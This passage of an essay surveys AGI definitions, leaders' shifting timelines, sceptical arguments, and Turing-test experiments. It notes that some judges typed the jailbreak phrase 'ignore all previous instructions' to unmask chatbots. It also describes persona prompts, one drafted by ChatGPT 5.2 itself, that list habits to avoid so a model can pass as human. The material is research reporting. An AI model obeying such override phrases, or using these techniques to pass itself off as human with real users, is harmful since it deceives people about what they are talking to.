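People on the already-here side answer that most humans would fail this test too. Hardly anyone has posed a famous conjecture, and only Einstein came up with general relativity in 1915 (David Hilbert got very near, but he had Einstein's ideas to work from). Chen and colleagues left revolutionary discoveries out of their requirements for this reason. Bach's standard is stricter still, because it requires learning much better than humans do, and no human meets it. Goertzel's complaint that Astra only does what he can do doesn't seem to count against a claim of human-level ability.

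The same reply applies to memory, though less well. Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, remained intelligent and could still hold a conversation. If he was generally intelligent, general intelligence can't require that ability. Bauschard adds that people routinely rely on notebooks, calculators and one another, so it isn't obvious why a machine should have to manage without saved notes.

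Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, not just those of the average person. He argues that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, and that the same kind of brain produced Einstein and everyone else, so nobody can be sure a system is fully general until it matches everything that such brains can do. His position is consistent, but it sets a higher standard than any of the four that people usually mean by "human-level", and no individual could meet it.

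Legg deals with the problem by setting two standards. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a December podcast episode, he separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things people can typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including its greatest achievements. Only full AGI requires originality like Einstein's, but minimal AGI still requires learning, since nearly every adult can start a job badly and become decent at it within months. Molaison, though intelligent, could not have held an office job. The objection is therefore strong against the demand for genius but weak against Patel, who asks only for what an ordinary new employee does.

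### Kurzweil's reasoning for 2029

Ray Kurzweil gave 2029 as his date in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He defended it in a 2002 essay, "A Wager on the Turing Test: Why I Think I Will Win", written to accompany his $20,000 bet.

Half of the case is about computing. Kurzweil held that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and about every year by the end. People underestimate such growth because they expect the next decade to repeat the last. One doubling a year from 2002 to 2029 multiplies computing power per dollar by 2^27, or about 134 million. He estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. His 1999 book predicted that a thousand-dollar computer would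 reach that speed in 2019. He expected the software to take longer, and much of it to come from studying the brain with increasingly detailed scans.

The other half is about language. Kurzweil thought Turing's great insight was that written language can carry any human thought. He argued that only a machine with human-level intelligence could withstand the questioning, because the judge can jump from childhood memories to current events to a joke. Blaise Agüera y Arcas made a similar suggestion to Musser in 2026, calling language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser points out that people's other abilities don't all depend on language, since some patients who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess.

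Both halves of Kurzweil's argument now look weaker. The computing half depends heavily on the doubling time. At eighteen months instead of twelve, growth over those 27 years is about 260,000-fold, which is 500 times less. Today's chatbots also learned from text, not from brain scans as he expected. Kurzweil could still be right about the year, but only partly for his original reasons. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games weakens the language half, because it shows that a short chat doesn't require the whole of human thought, or at least that judges don't test for it. His bet requires hours of questioning, which fits his argument much better. Mitch Kapor, the software entrepreneur who took the other side of the bet, thought the argument would fail even then, because human conversation depends on having a body, emotions and a life, which no amount of reading can supply.

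Kurzweil kept the date in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. By then it no longer looked bold, and some company leaders were predicting earlier dates.

### What the leaders predict, and how their dates have moved

In 2026, Hassabis spoke repeatedly about when he expected AGI to arrive. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), traces the changes in his prediction up to an October interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* also covers that interview. His definition of AGI stayed the same throughout.

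| When Hassabis spoke | What he said | In calendar dates | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

The number of years left in a forecast shrinks as time passes, so the calendar dates matter more. Between June and October, the middle of Hassabis's range moved fourteen months earlier, from about June 2030 to about April 2029. Kanchwala warns that other outlets give different figures for the start of the year, so exactly how Hassabis's estimate changed is in dispute. The October estimate is also a little surprising, because Hassabis had said in the conversation with Manyika, published in the first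 half of 2026, that he did not think current systems were close to AGI, and the institute's directors were still saying in September that AI lacked consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026). Hassabis seems to have become more confident that researchers will fix these faults, though he has not said that they have.

His colleague Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, recorded in 2023, he expected AGI around 2028, and in December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by that year, with full AGI within a decade. Hassabis's definition of AGI sounds like Legg's full AGI. So two founders of the same laboratory, both known for short timelines, may differ by several years on when the same thing will arrive, even though both forecasts would appear in a headline as "2028".

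Amodei avoids the term AGI. In August 2023 he told Patel that a model which seemed like a generally well-educated person through an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. That is close to the plainest sense of a human-level chatbot, and the three years ended in the summer of 2026. His later forecasts are for much more capable AI. In an October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", he described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. He thought it could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2025, Kanchwala notes, he gave two to three years for AI that would outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task. That March, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of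 Technology", Amodei wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but possibly much further. His earliest date for powerful AI therefore slipped from 2026 to 2027 between the two essays.

Altman's forecast is harder to state because he keeps changing what he is forecasting. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In January 2025 Altman told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By August he said that AGI was not a very useful term. At a summit in India in February 2026 he spoke of superintelligence instead, and said that early versions of it might be only a couple of years away. That points to 2028, which is within the period he had given for AGI, though superintelligence ought to be much harder to achieve. OpenAI has also become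 vaguer about AGI. Bauschard reports that Brockman described it at Astra's launch as more of a mission or spiritual concept.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved the other way. In its April 2025 scenario, "AI 2027", AI takes over programming early in 2027, then speeds up AI research, and reaches superintelligence by about the end of that year. In January 2026 Kokotajlo said that progress was running "somewhat slower" than the scenario. He pushed his dates back by years, but Voss (2026) overstates the change in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, which presents it as a move in his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Later in the same article, 2034 is the date for superintelligence,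 and systems that program autonomously come in the early 2030s. The revision came months before Astra's release.

### "A few years" has been promised before

People who doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon point out that leading researchers have predicted it too early before. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, although Minsky disputed the quotation.

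Some forecasters have not pushed back their dates for AGI. This is a better reply to the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away than the usual one, that this time the systems exist and people use them every day, though that is true and has some weight. Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999. Legg was already giving 2028 as his average estimate on his blog in 2011, when very few researchers would name a year at all. Hassabis has moved his date earlier. Amodei's 2023 forecast about an hour's conversation looks respectable now, however his later ones turn out.

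However, Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI and the AI Futures Project's whole timetable have both moved later. A forecast that stays the same isn't necessarily accurate, and neither Kurzweil's nor Legg's can be judged for another two years or so. The forecasters' interests also matter. Hassabis told Axios that he had deliberately picked "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. He, Amodei and Altman all help to run companies that raise money on the expectation of AGI. Kokotajlo doesn't, and of the forecasters here he moved his date back the furthest. One case isn't proof of bias, but it would be rash to treat the executives' agreement as several independent opinions. Kanchwala similarly cautions that their definitions differ and that a forecast they share may still be wrong.

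The list of missing abilities is a better check than the dates because it can be compared from year to year. In January 2025 Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. About a year later his list still included reasoning and memory, along with consistency, creativity and continual learning. Models have since become able to learn a new game, at least in ARC-AGI-3's environments, but not to learn a job in Patel's sense of still being better at it a month later.

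## The view that present methods will not produce them soon

Mitch Kapor, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think chatbots lack some human abilities because of how the systems learn, so fixing one failure leaves its cause in place. People who expect human-level chatbots within a few years treat the missing abilities as separate problems that engineers can solve one at a time. The three critics focus on different abilities. Kapor's argument is about conversation. LeCun's is about understanding the physical world, which a chatbot could do badly and still talk well. Marcus is mainly worried about reliability in unfamiliar situations, which matters much more at work than in conversation.

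### Kapor on what nobody writes down

Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, took the other side of Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test. Each gives his reasons in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002).

Kapor argues that the judge can ask about anything in human experience, and that the problem is "what the computer does not know and cannot know". People know how things feel, smell and taste because they have bodies, and their emotions shape what they are able to think. They learn mostly by living, and reading adds to what they learn. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words, so it isn't written down anywhere. A machine that had read everything would therefore still have gaps in its knowledge, and a good judge would look for them.

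Some of Kapor's argument has held up. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect SAT score or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both rely on recalling facts, and IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He was also right to doubt Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain from scans.

But Kurzweil had also expected machines to learn by reading, and Kapor said that this would fail. It is the part of the plan that worked. Tacit knowledge seems to leave a lot of traces in text. No writer can say everything about carrying a sleeping child upstairs, but thousands of writers have each said something. There is a human parallel in people blind from birth, who learn from talk alone that orange is closer to red than to blue. (Kapor could fairly reply that they have had bodies and feelings all along.)

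Kurzweil answered in 2002 that the test requires convincing responses to emotion, whether or not any experience lies behind them. The rules let every candidate, human or machine, invent a life story, as novelists do. Kurzweil's answer seems right. Kapor argues that a computer cannot talk as if it had experiences because it has none, but this conclusion doesn't follow. It is also false for short chats, as Jones and Bergen's experiment with GPT-4.5 showed.

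But Kapor had in mind "a smart judge bent on exposing it", and the bet gives each judge two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer must fool two of the three judges, and its median ranking for humanness must at least equal those of two of the people. Kapor may well win, although the reason he gave for expecting to win now looks weak.

### LeCun on text and the world

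LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, led AI research at Meta before leaving to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. He argues that predicting text does not give a system a model of the world, an internal picture of how things behave that lets it work out the results of an action. Babies and cats acquire such a model by watching and doing, without words.

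One of LeCun's arguments compares how much data language models and children receive. In 2024 he estimated that the largest language models learned from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried roughly 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, or fifty times as much. Most of it is repetition, but LeCun says repetition makes regularities learnable. Blind children are a bigger problem for his argument, because they grow up just as intelligent on a small fraction of those bytes. He can appeal to touch and movement instead, but then the byte count no longer supports his argument.

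He has also argued that systems which write one fragment at a time are bound to go wrong, because small errors compound as they do over the steps of a long job. If each fragment has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the system cannot recover from an error, an answer of *n* fragments is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*.

A result in research mathematics provided an unusually clean test of this view in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Aaronson meant the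 title to mock the sceptics. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release.

If only one line in a million had gone wrong, and errors could not be corrected, the chance of getting all 17.4 million lines right would have been about three in a hundred million. The arithmetic is correct, so the assumption that errors cannot be corrected must be wrong, at least here, because the checker rejects a faulty step and the model can try again. LeCun's formula applies better where nothing catches the mistakes.

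Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence. Driverless taxis exist, but they depend on specialised sensors and huge amounts of driving data, whereas a teenager, as LeCun often points out, learns to drive in about twenty hours. That is a reasonable complaint about machine intelligence in general, but it has little to do with chatbots, since many people who can't drive converse very well.

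LeCun's latest evidence is a study that he and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October 2026. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports their claim that a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If so, size is a poor substitute for suitable data, though the larger model might still have some picture of the world. LeCun, like Huang, has a company with a stake in the answer.

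GPT-6 Astra is evidence against the stronger claim that language models have no world model. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, it wrote itself compact notes and used them to choose its moves. For one puzzle, the notes recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. That is a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a tiny world that, unlike a kitchen, is easy to describe in symbols.

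Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* helps explain why LeCun and his opponents are often arguing about different things. Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988, is that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. A computer can do advanced mathematics long before a robot can fold laundry. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, says that once machines' trouble with handling objects became obvious, common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer. LeCun never accepted the narrower definitions. Matching people in conversation is a narrower goal still, so someone can agree with him about the physical world and still think that chatbots have already reached it.

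### Marcus on reliability

Marcus wants AGI to be "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", not merely better than most untrained people most of the time. He thinks language models cannot meet this standard because of what researchers call distribution shift. A neural network does well on new cases that resemble its training examples and much less well on cases that don't. More training data widens the range of cases it handles well, but some cases still fall outside it. Users can't tell where that range ends, so a chatbot that has just been brilliant may unexpectedly blunder on the next question.

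Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit rules and variables of logic and ordinary programming. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the idea that scale alone would be enough, and that the idea had failed. By December he was calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

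He has relied on a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers, which he called pivotal in a passage reposted on dailyplanet.leaflet.pub. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the puzzle for short stacks, but their performance collapsed on taller ones. Critics objected that some of the models were running out of room to write their answers. A stack of ten discs takes 1,023 moves, and most people would also make a mistake writing them all out. A medical study that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite is more worrying. Models still gave accurate answers when key inputs were missing, but their answers became unstable after minor changes to the questions. This suggests that the accuracy came partly from something other than the details of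 the case. Both studies tested 2025 models.

Marcus's claim has softened a little since. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still finds the systems unreliable and bad at following instructions, but concedes that "there is an argument that things are improving", though perhaps too slowly to justify the trillions invested. Whether AI earns back its cost is separate from whether a chatbot matches a person. Marcus has also been wrong about timing. In July 2024 he predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out". In November 2026 he admitted that the high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

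### His replies to Astra and the Riemann proof

Marcus replied within hours to Huang's announcement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester, he wrote that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. In a post he labelled very tentative, Marcus called the model itself, Astra, impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He complained that enthusiasts had seen it early and sceptics had not, and noted that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

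He also found Astra's puzzle notes "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He has a point about what was missing. But if those notes are what he was asking for, a company that builds language models produced them by extending its models, which weakens his case that the present line of work would not supply it.

Astra's scores fit his guess that it would do best where answers can be checked. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, compares Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test with its 41.4% on a test of office workflows. The contrast is only suggestive, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale and these come with no human scores. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told ACS he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

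The Riemann proof was a harder case for Marcus. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to read too much into it. He pointed out that a brilliant mathematician had steered the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. The proof reminded him of Deep Blue, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

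The brute-force charge has not held up well. Marcus cited a length of 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and put the real one at about 60,000. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). The point about human guidance is correct for this proof, but Torres also mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

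Marcus's point about checking is much stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity and is among the people most alarmed by the proof, partly agrees with it. He wrote that the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus thinks that little outside mathematics fits that description, while Yudkowsky thinks that AI research does. Conversation is a difficult case for both of them, because no program can certify a letter of condolence, yet chatbots were writing decent ones years before they proved anything famous. The lack of a checker does affect whether the user can trust the facts in a fluent answer.

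### The AAAI survey

Sceptics most often quote a figure from a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Voss reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. The AAAI's report uses the phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI. That phrase includes no date, no definition of AGI and no account of what counts as scaling up.

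The survey result is weak evidence that human-level chatbots will not arrive soon, because a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect one or two new ideas to lead to AGI by 2029. Hassabis, who leaves open whether bigger models will be enough, is close to that position. The question also did not mention chatbots or conversation.

Some sceptics think scaling will run out by a particular date. Tim Dettmers, who works on making AI hardware more efficient, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. According to figures given by Voss, one generation of Nvidia chips tripled performance while using 1.7 times the power. The next multiplied performance by 2.5, but again used 1.7 times the power and needed twice the chip area. The improvement in performance per watt therefore fell from about 1.8-fold to 1.5-fold. Hardware efficiency is only one input to AI progress,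 however, and the abilities of models showed no sign of stalling in 2026.

How far the results of 2026 count against the 76% depends on what they meant by "current approaches". Astra is more than a bigger text predictor. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check, which teaches them to work at length before replying. They also give the models tools, such as Lean or the ability to write and run code, and ways to keep earlier reasoning. Keeping earlier reasoning probably explains much of the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Reasoning models had been on sale for about six months when the AAAI published its survey, so some respondents may have counted them as current and others not. These additions could support the view that bigger text predictors would not be enough, but they are harder to explain if language models are a dead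 end.

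## Whether people can tell chatbots from humans, and what that proves

Since 2023, researchers have tested many times whether people mistake a chatbot for a person, and the results vary widely. In one test, judges spotted the machine in 36 games out of 37, while in another they picked the chatbot over a real person as the human nearly three times out of four. Much of the difference seems to come from how the experimenters told the model to behave.

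In the first large tests, a judge chatted with one partner and then said whether it was human. An online game from 2023, Human or Not?, paired each player with a person or a bot for two minutes. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month, and that they were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. In a five-minute test from May 2024, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, but they took real people for human more often, in 67%. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) also reports the 67% figure.

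That result shows the weakness of the two-party format, in which a generous judge can call everyone human. In the three-party format, the judge talks to one human and one machine, so a judge who calls the machine human must also call the real person a machine.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The main evidence for the claim that chatbots pass the Turing test is a three-party experiment that Jones and Bergen described in a March 2025 preprint. *PNAS* published a longer version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026 (Jones and Bergen, 2026). For the original experiment, they recruited 284 people, 126 of them psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 from Prolific. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, and messages could run to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's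 replies according to their length so that speed would not give it away. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in a little over four minutes.

These are the win rates, meaning the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
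| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 111 of its 147 games against Prolific participants. If the judges had only been guessing, it would have won half its games on average, or 73.5. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is the square root of 147 × ½ × ½, or about 6.06 wins. GPT-4.5 was 37.5 wins above the average, which is 6.2 standard errors. (The paper's own statistical model gives 5.87.) Luck would produce a result like that less than once in a billion experiments. A handful of gullible people can't explain it either, because each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once.

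LLaMa, an open model from Meta, has a weaker claim to passing. Its 56% is not significantly different from 50%, which is all that Jones and Bergen require for a pass. Careless judges or too few games could also produce that result. The experiment included ELIZA to check for carelessness. Judges in both groups usually identified it correctly, so they were paying enough attention to catch a weak program. GPT-4.5's 73% needs less defending because carelessness would pull its score towards 50%.

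### What the persona prompt added

The prompt without a persona stated that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included the rules, a description of the screen, recent news, and local knowledge such as the participants' pay or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt included all this and added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, in which this prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did best. The published figures come from new games, so picking the best performer did not inflate them.

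Playing a character roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Without the character, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability both times, so a low score in this test isn't good evidence that a model lacks either.

Jones and Bergen credit the machine, rather than the researchers who prompted it, with passing the test, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass. But they agree that it matters that the models couldn't work out for themselves how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

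A newer model seems to have that ability. For a test in Finland in May 2026, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details and occasionally dodges a question. The prompt also listed habits to avoid that give chatbots away, including bullet points, carefully balanced arguments, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too fast. The researchers added only an instruction about the length of the answers, and the judges could not reliably pick out the model.

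### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, whereas Turing had imagined an interrogator who would ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves. In 61% of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games.

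The most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a phrase like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override a model's instructions. Few judges did either, and it isn't clear whether these tactics helped or better judges were just more likely to try them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that they can easily imitate such descriptions.

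That counts against Mitch Kapor's expectation that questions about bodily experience would expose the machine. A 2025 Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven helped to run, supports him better. The model used the slang and got the facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Such questions may work when the judge has had the experience and knows what people who have had it tend to say. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges asked about things that everybody has read about.

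When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said that they could just tell. They were right more often when they cited how directly a witness answered questions. Undergraduates did better than Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask each other about campus slang and where to have lunch. They still chose GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students in 69% of games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference.

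### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Many people's first objection is that five minutes is too short, so Jones and Bergen reran the test with 205 more people from Prolific and made every game last the full fifteen minutes. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the same persona prompt to GPT-5, which won 89 of 150 games (59%). LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

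Both language models passed again, but GPT-5 was only about 2.3 standard errors above chance, so the evidence that it beat the humans is much weaker than it was for GPT-4.5. The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games and ELIZA 27%. Both win rates fell in the longer games, each by about 1.6 standard errors, which is too little to rule out chance. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% is weaker evidence of this, because the model changed along with the time limit, and the prompt had already been shown to work with GPT-4.5.

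Nobody seems to have published a test as demanding as Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, which calls for two-hour interviews. Some of the Finnish games lasted as long as 100 minutes, but the judges also had to answer questions, and the typical game had only five questions.

### Why other tests came out differently

Two months before the preprint, Temtsin and colleagues, most of them at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, had reported a nearly complete failure by GPT-4-Turbo. To follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before, they also ran his original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and counted the machine as passing only if judges did no better against it than against the man. The judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing, and GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 (97%).

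The games had no time limit, and those against the machine lasted about fourteen minutes on average. Temtsin and colleagues consider the usual five minutes a serious flaw in other people's tests. But extra time can't be the main reason their judges did so well, because Jones and Bergen's judges did no better than chance with fifteen minutes. Temtsin and colleagues also found no link between a game's length and whether the judge was right, although judges were wrong in only one game against the machine, so a link would have been hard to detect.

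The prompt is a more likely cause. It told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the university, to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and to make frequent grammatical errors, a combination few students use when chatting. It also told the model to pause before replying, which a language model can't do unless the surrounding software delays its answer. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model. And the judges were probably more serious, since they sat in a supervised room and rehearsed the procedure beforehand, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges took part online for money or course credit. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that a capable model with an unsuitable prompt can do far worse than ELIZA did in San Diego.

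In the Turing Hotel experiment, Di Maio and colleagues put people and machines in chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked everyone, machines included, who the humans were. Human participants named every human and no machine 72% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. But the machines were small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters (LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion), and their messages were too long, averaging more than three times the 5.3 words that people wrote. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Only 17 people took part, 13 of them from computing, so the result is weak evidence about the general public, and it is no evidence about the best models because none were tested.

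The model also passed in the Finnish study, but the evidence is weaker. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would catch it, because training data contains much less Finnish than English, everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard, and in earlier imitation games even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in the country had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This is consistent with guessing, but with 33 firm verdicts the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so judges who were really right two-thirds of the time could have produced the same score. The software also instructed the model to match the length of the human's answer each time, which removed one of the clues that had worked in the Turing Hotel.

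| Test | Chatbot and prompt | Length of game | Judges right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, slangy young persona | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, no persona | Up to 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, slangy young persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | No limit, average 14 minutes | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, persona it wrote itself | 30 to 100 minutes | 47%, with 8% undecided |
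| Di Maio and colleagues | Four small open models, various personas | 3 minutes, in groups | 72% (guessing gives 12.5%) |

All of these tests used text. By voice, judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified about 73% of dialogues correctly.

The newest chatbot in the table is ChatGPT 5.2. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a three-party test of GPT-6 Astra or any other model from the second half of the year. These models could very likely match GPT-4.5 with a good prompt, though they might need a different one from GPT-4.5's. A stronger model isn't automatically harder to spot, as GPT-4o's 21% without a persona shows.

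### Would a perfect score prove intelligence?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that a chatbot could fool any judge for the full length of a test and still have no intelligence. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations in a test of fixed length is finite, although enormous. In principle, then, programmers could store in a machine every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. Whenever the judge typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far and print the next line. Its replies would always be sensible, but it would only be looking them up, and any intelligence in them would belong to the programmers. Block concludes that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

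The look-up table in Tim Maudlin's reply to the *Nature* article is the same device as Block's, and even for a short game it would be impossibly large. If a conversation has eight messages of ten words each, with ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10^80 possible conversations, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that such a table be possible in principle. But GPT-4.5 is not looking up whole conversations, so if it passes without intelligence, it must do so in some other way.

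Some philosophers reject the argument even in principle. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. If that is right, a good enough behavioural test could detect that lack.

ELIZA, which won 23% of its games, is a more practical reason for doubt than Block's machine. Jones and Bergen found that many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it wasn't what they expected from AI, not because they found it clever. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

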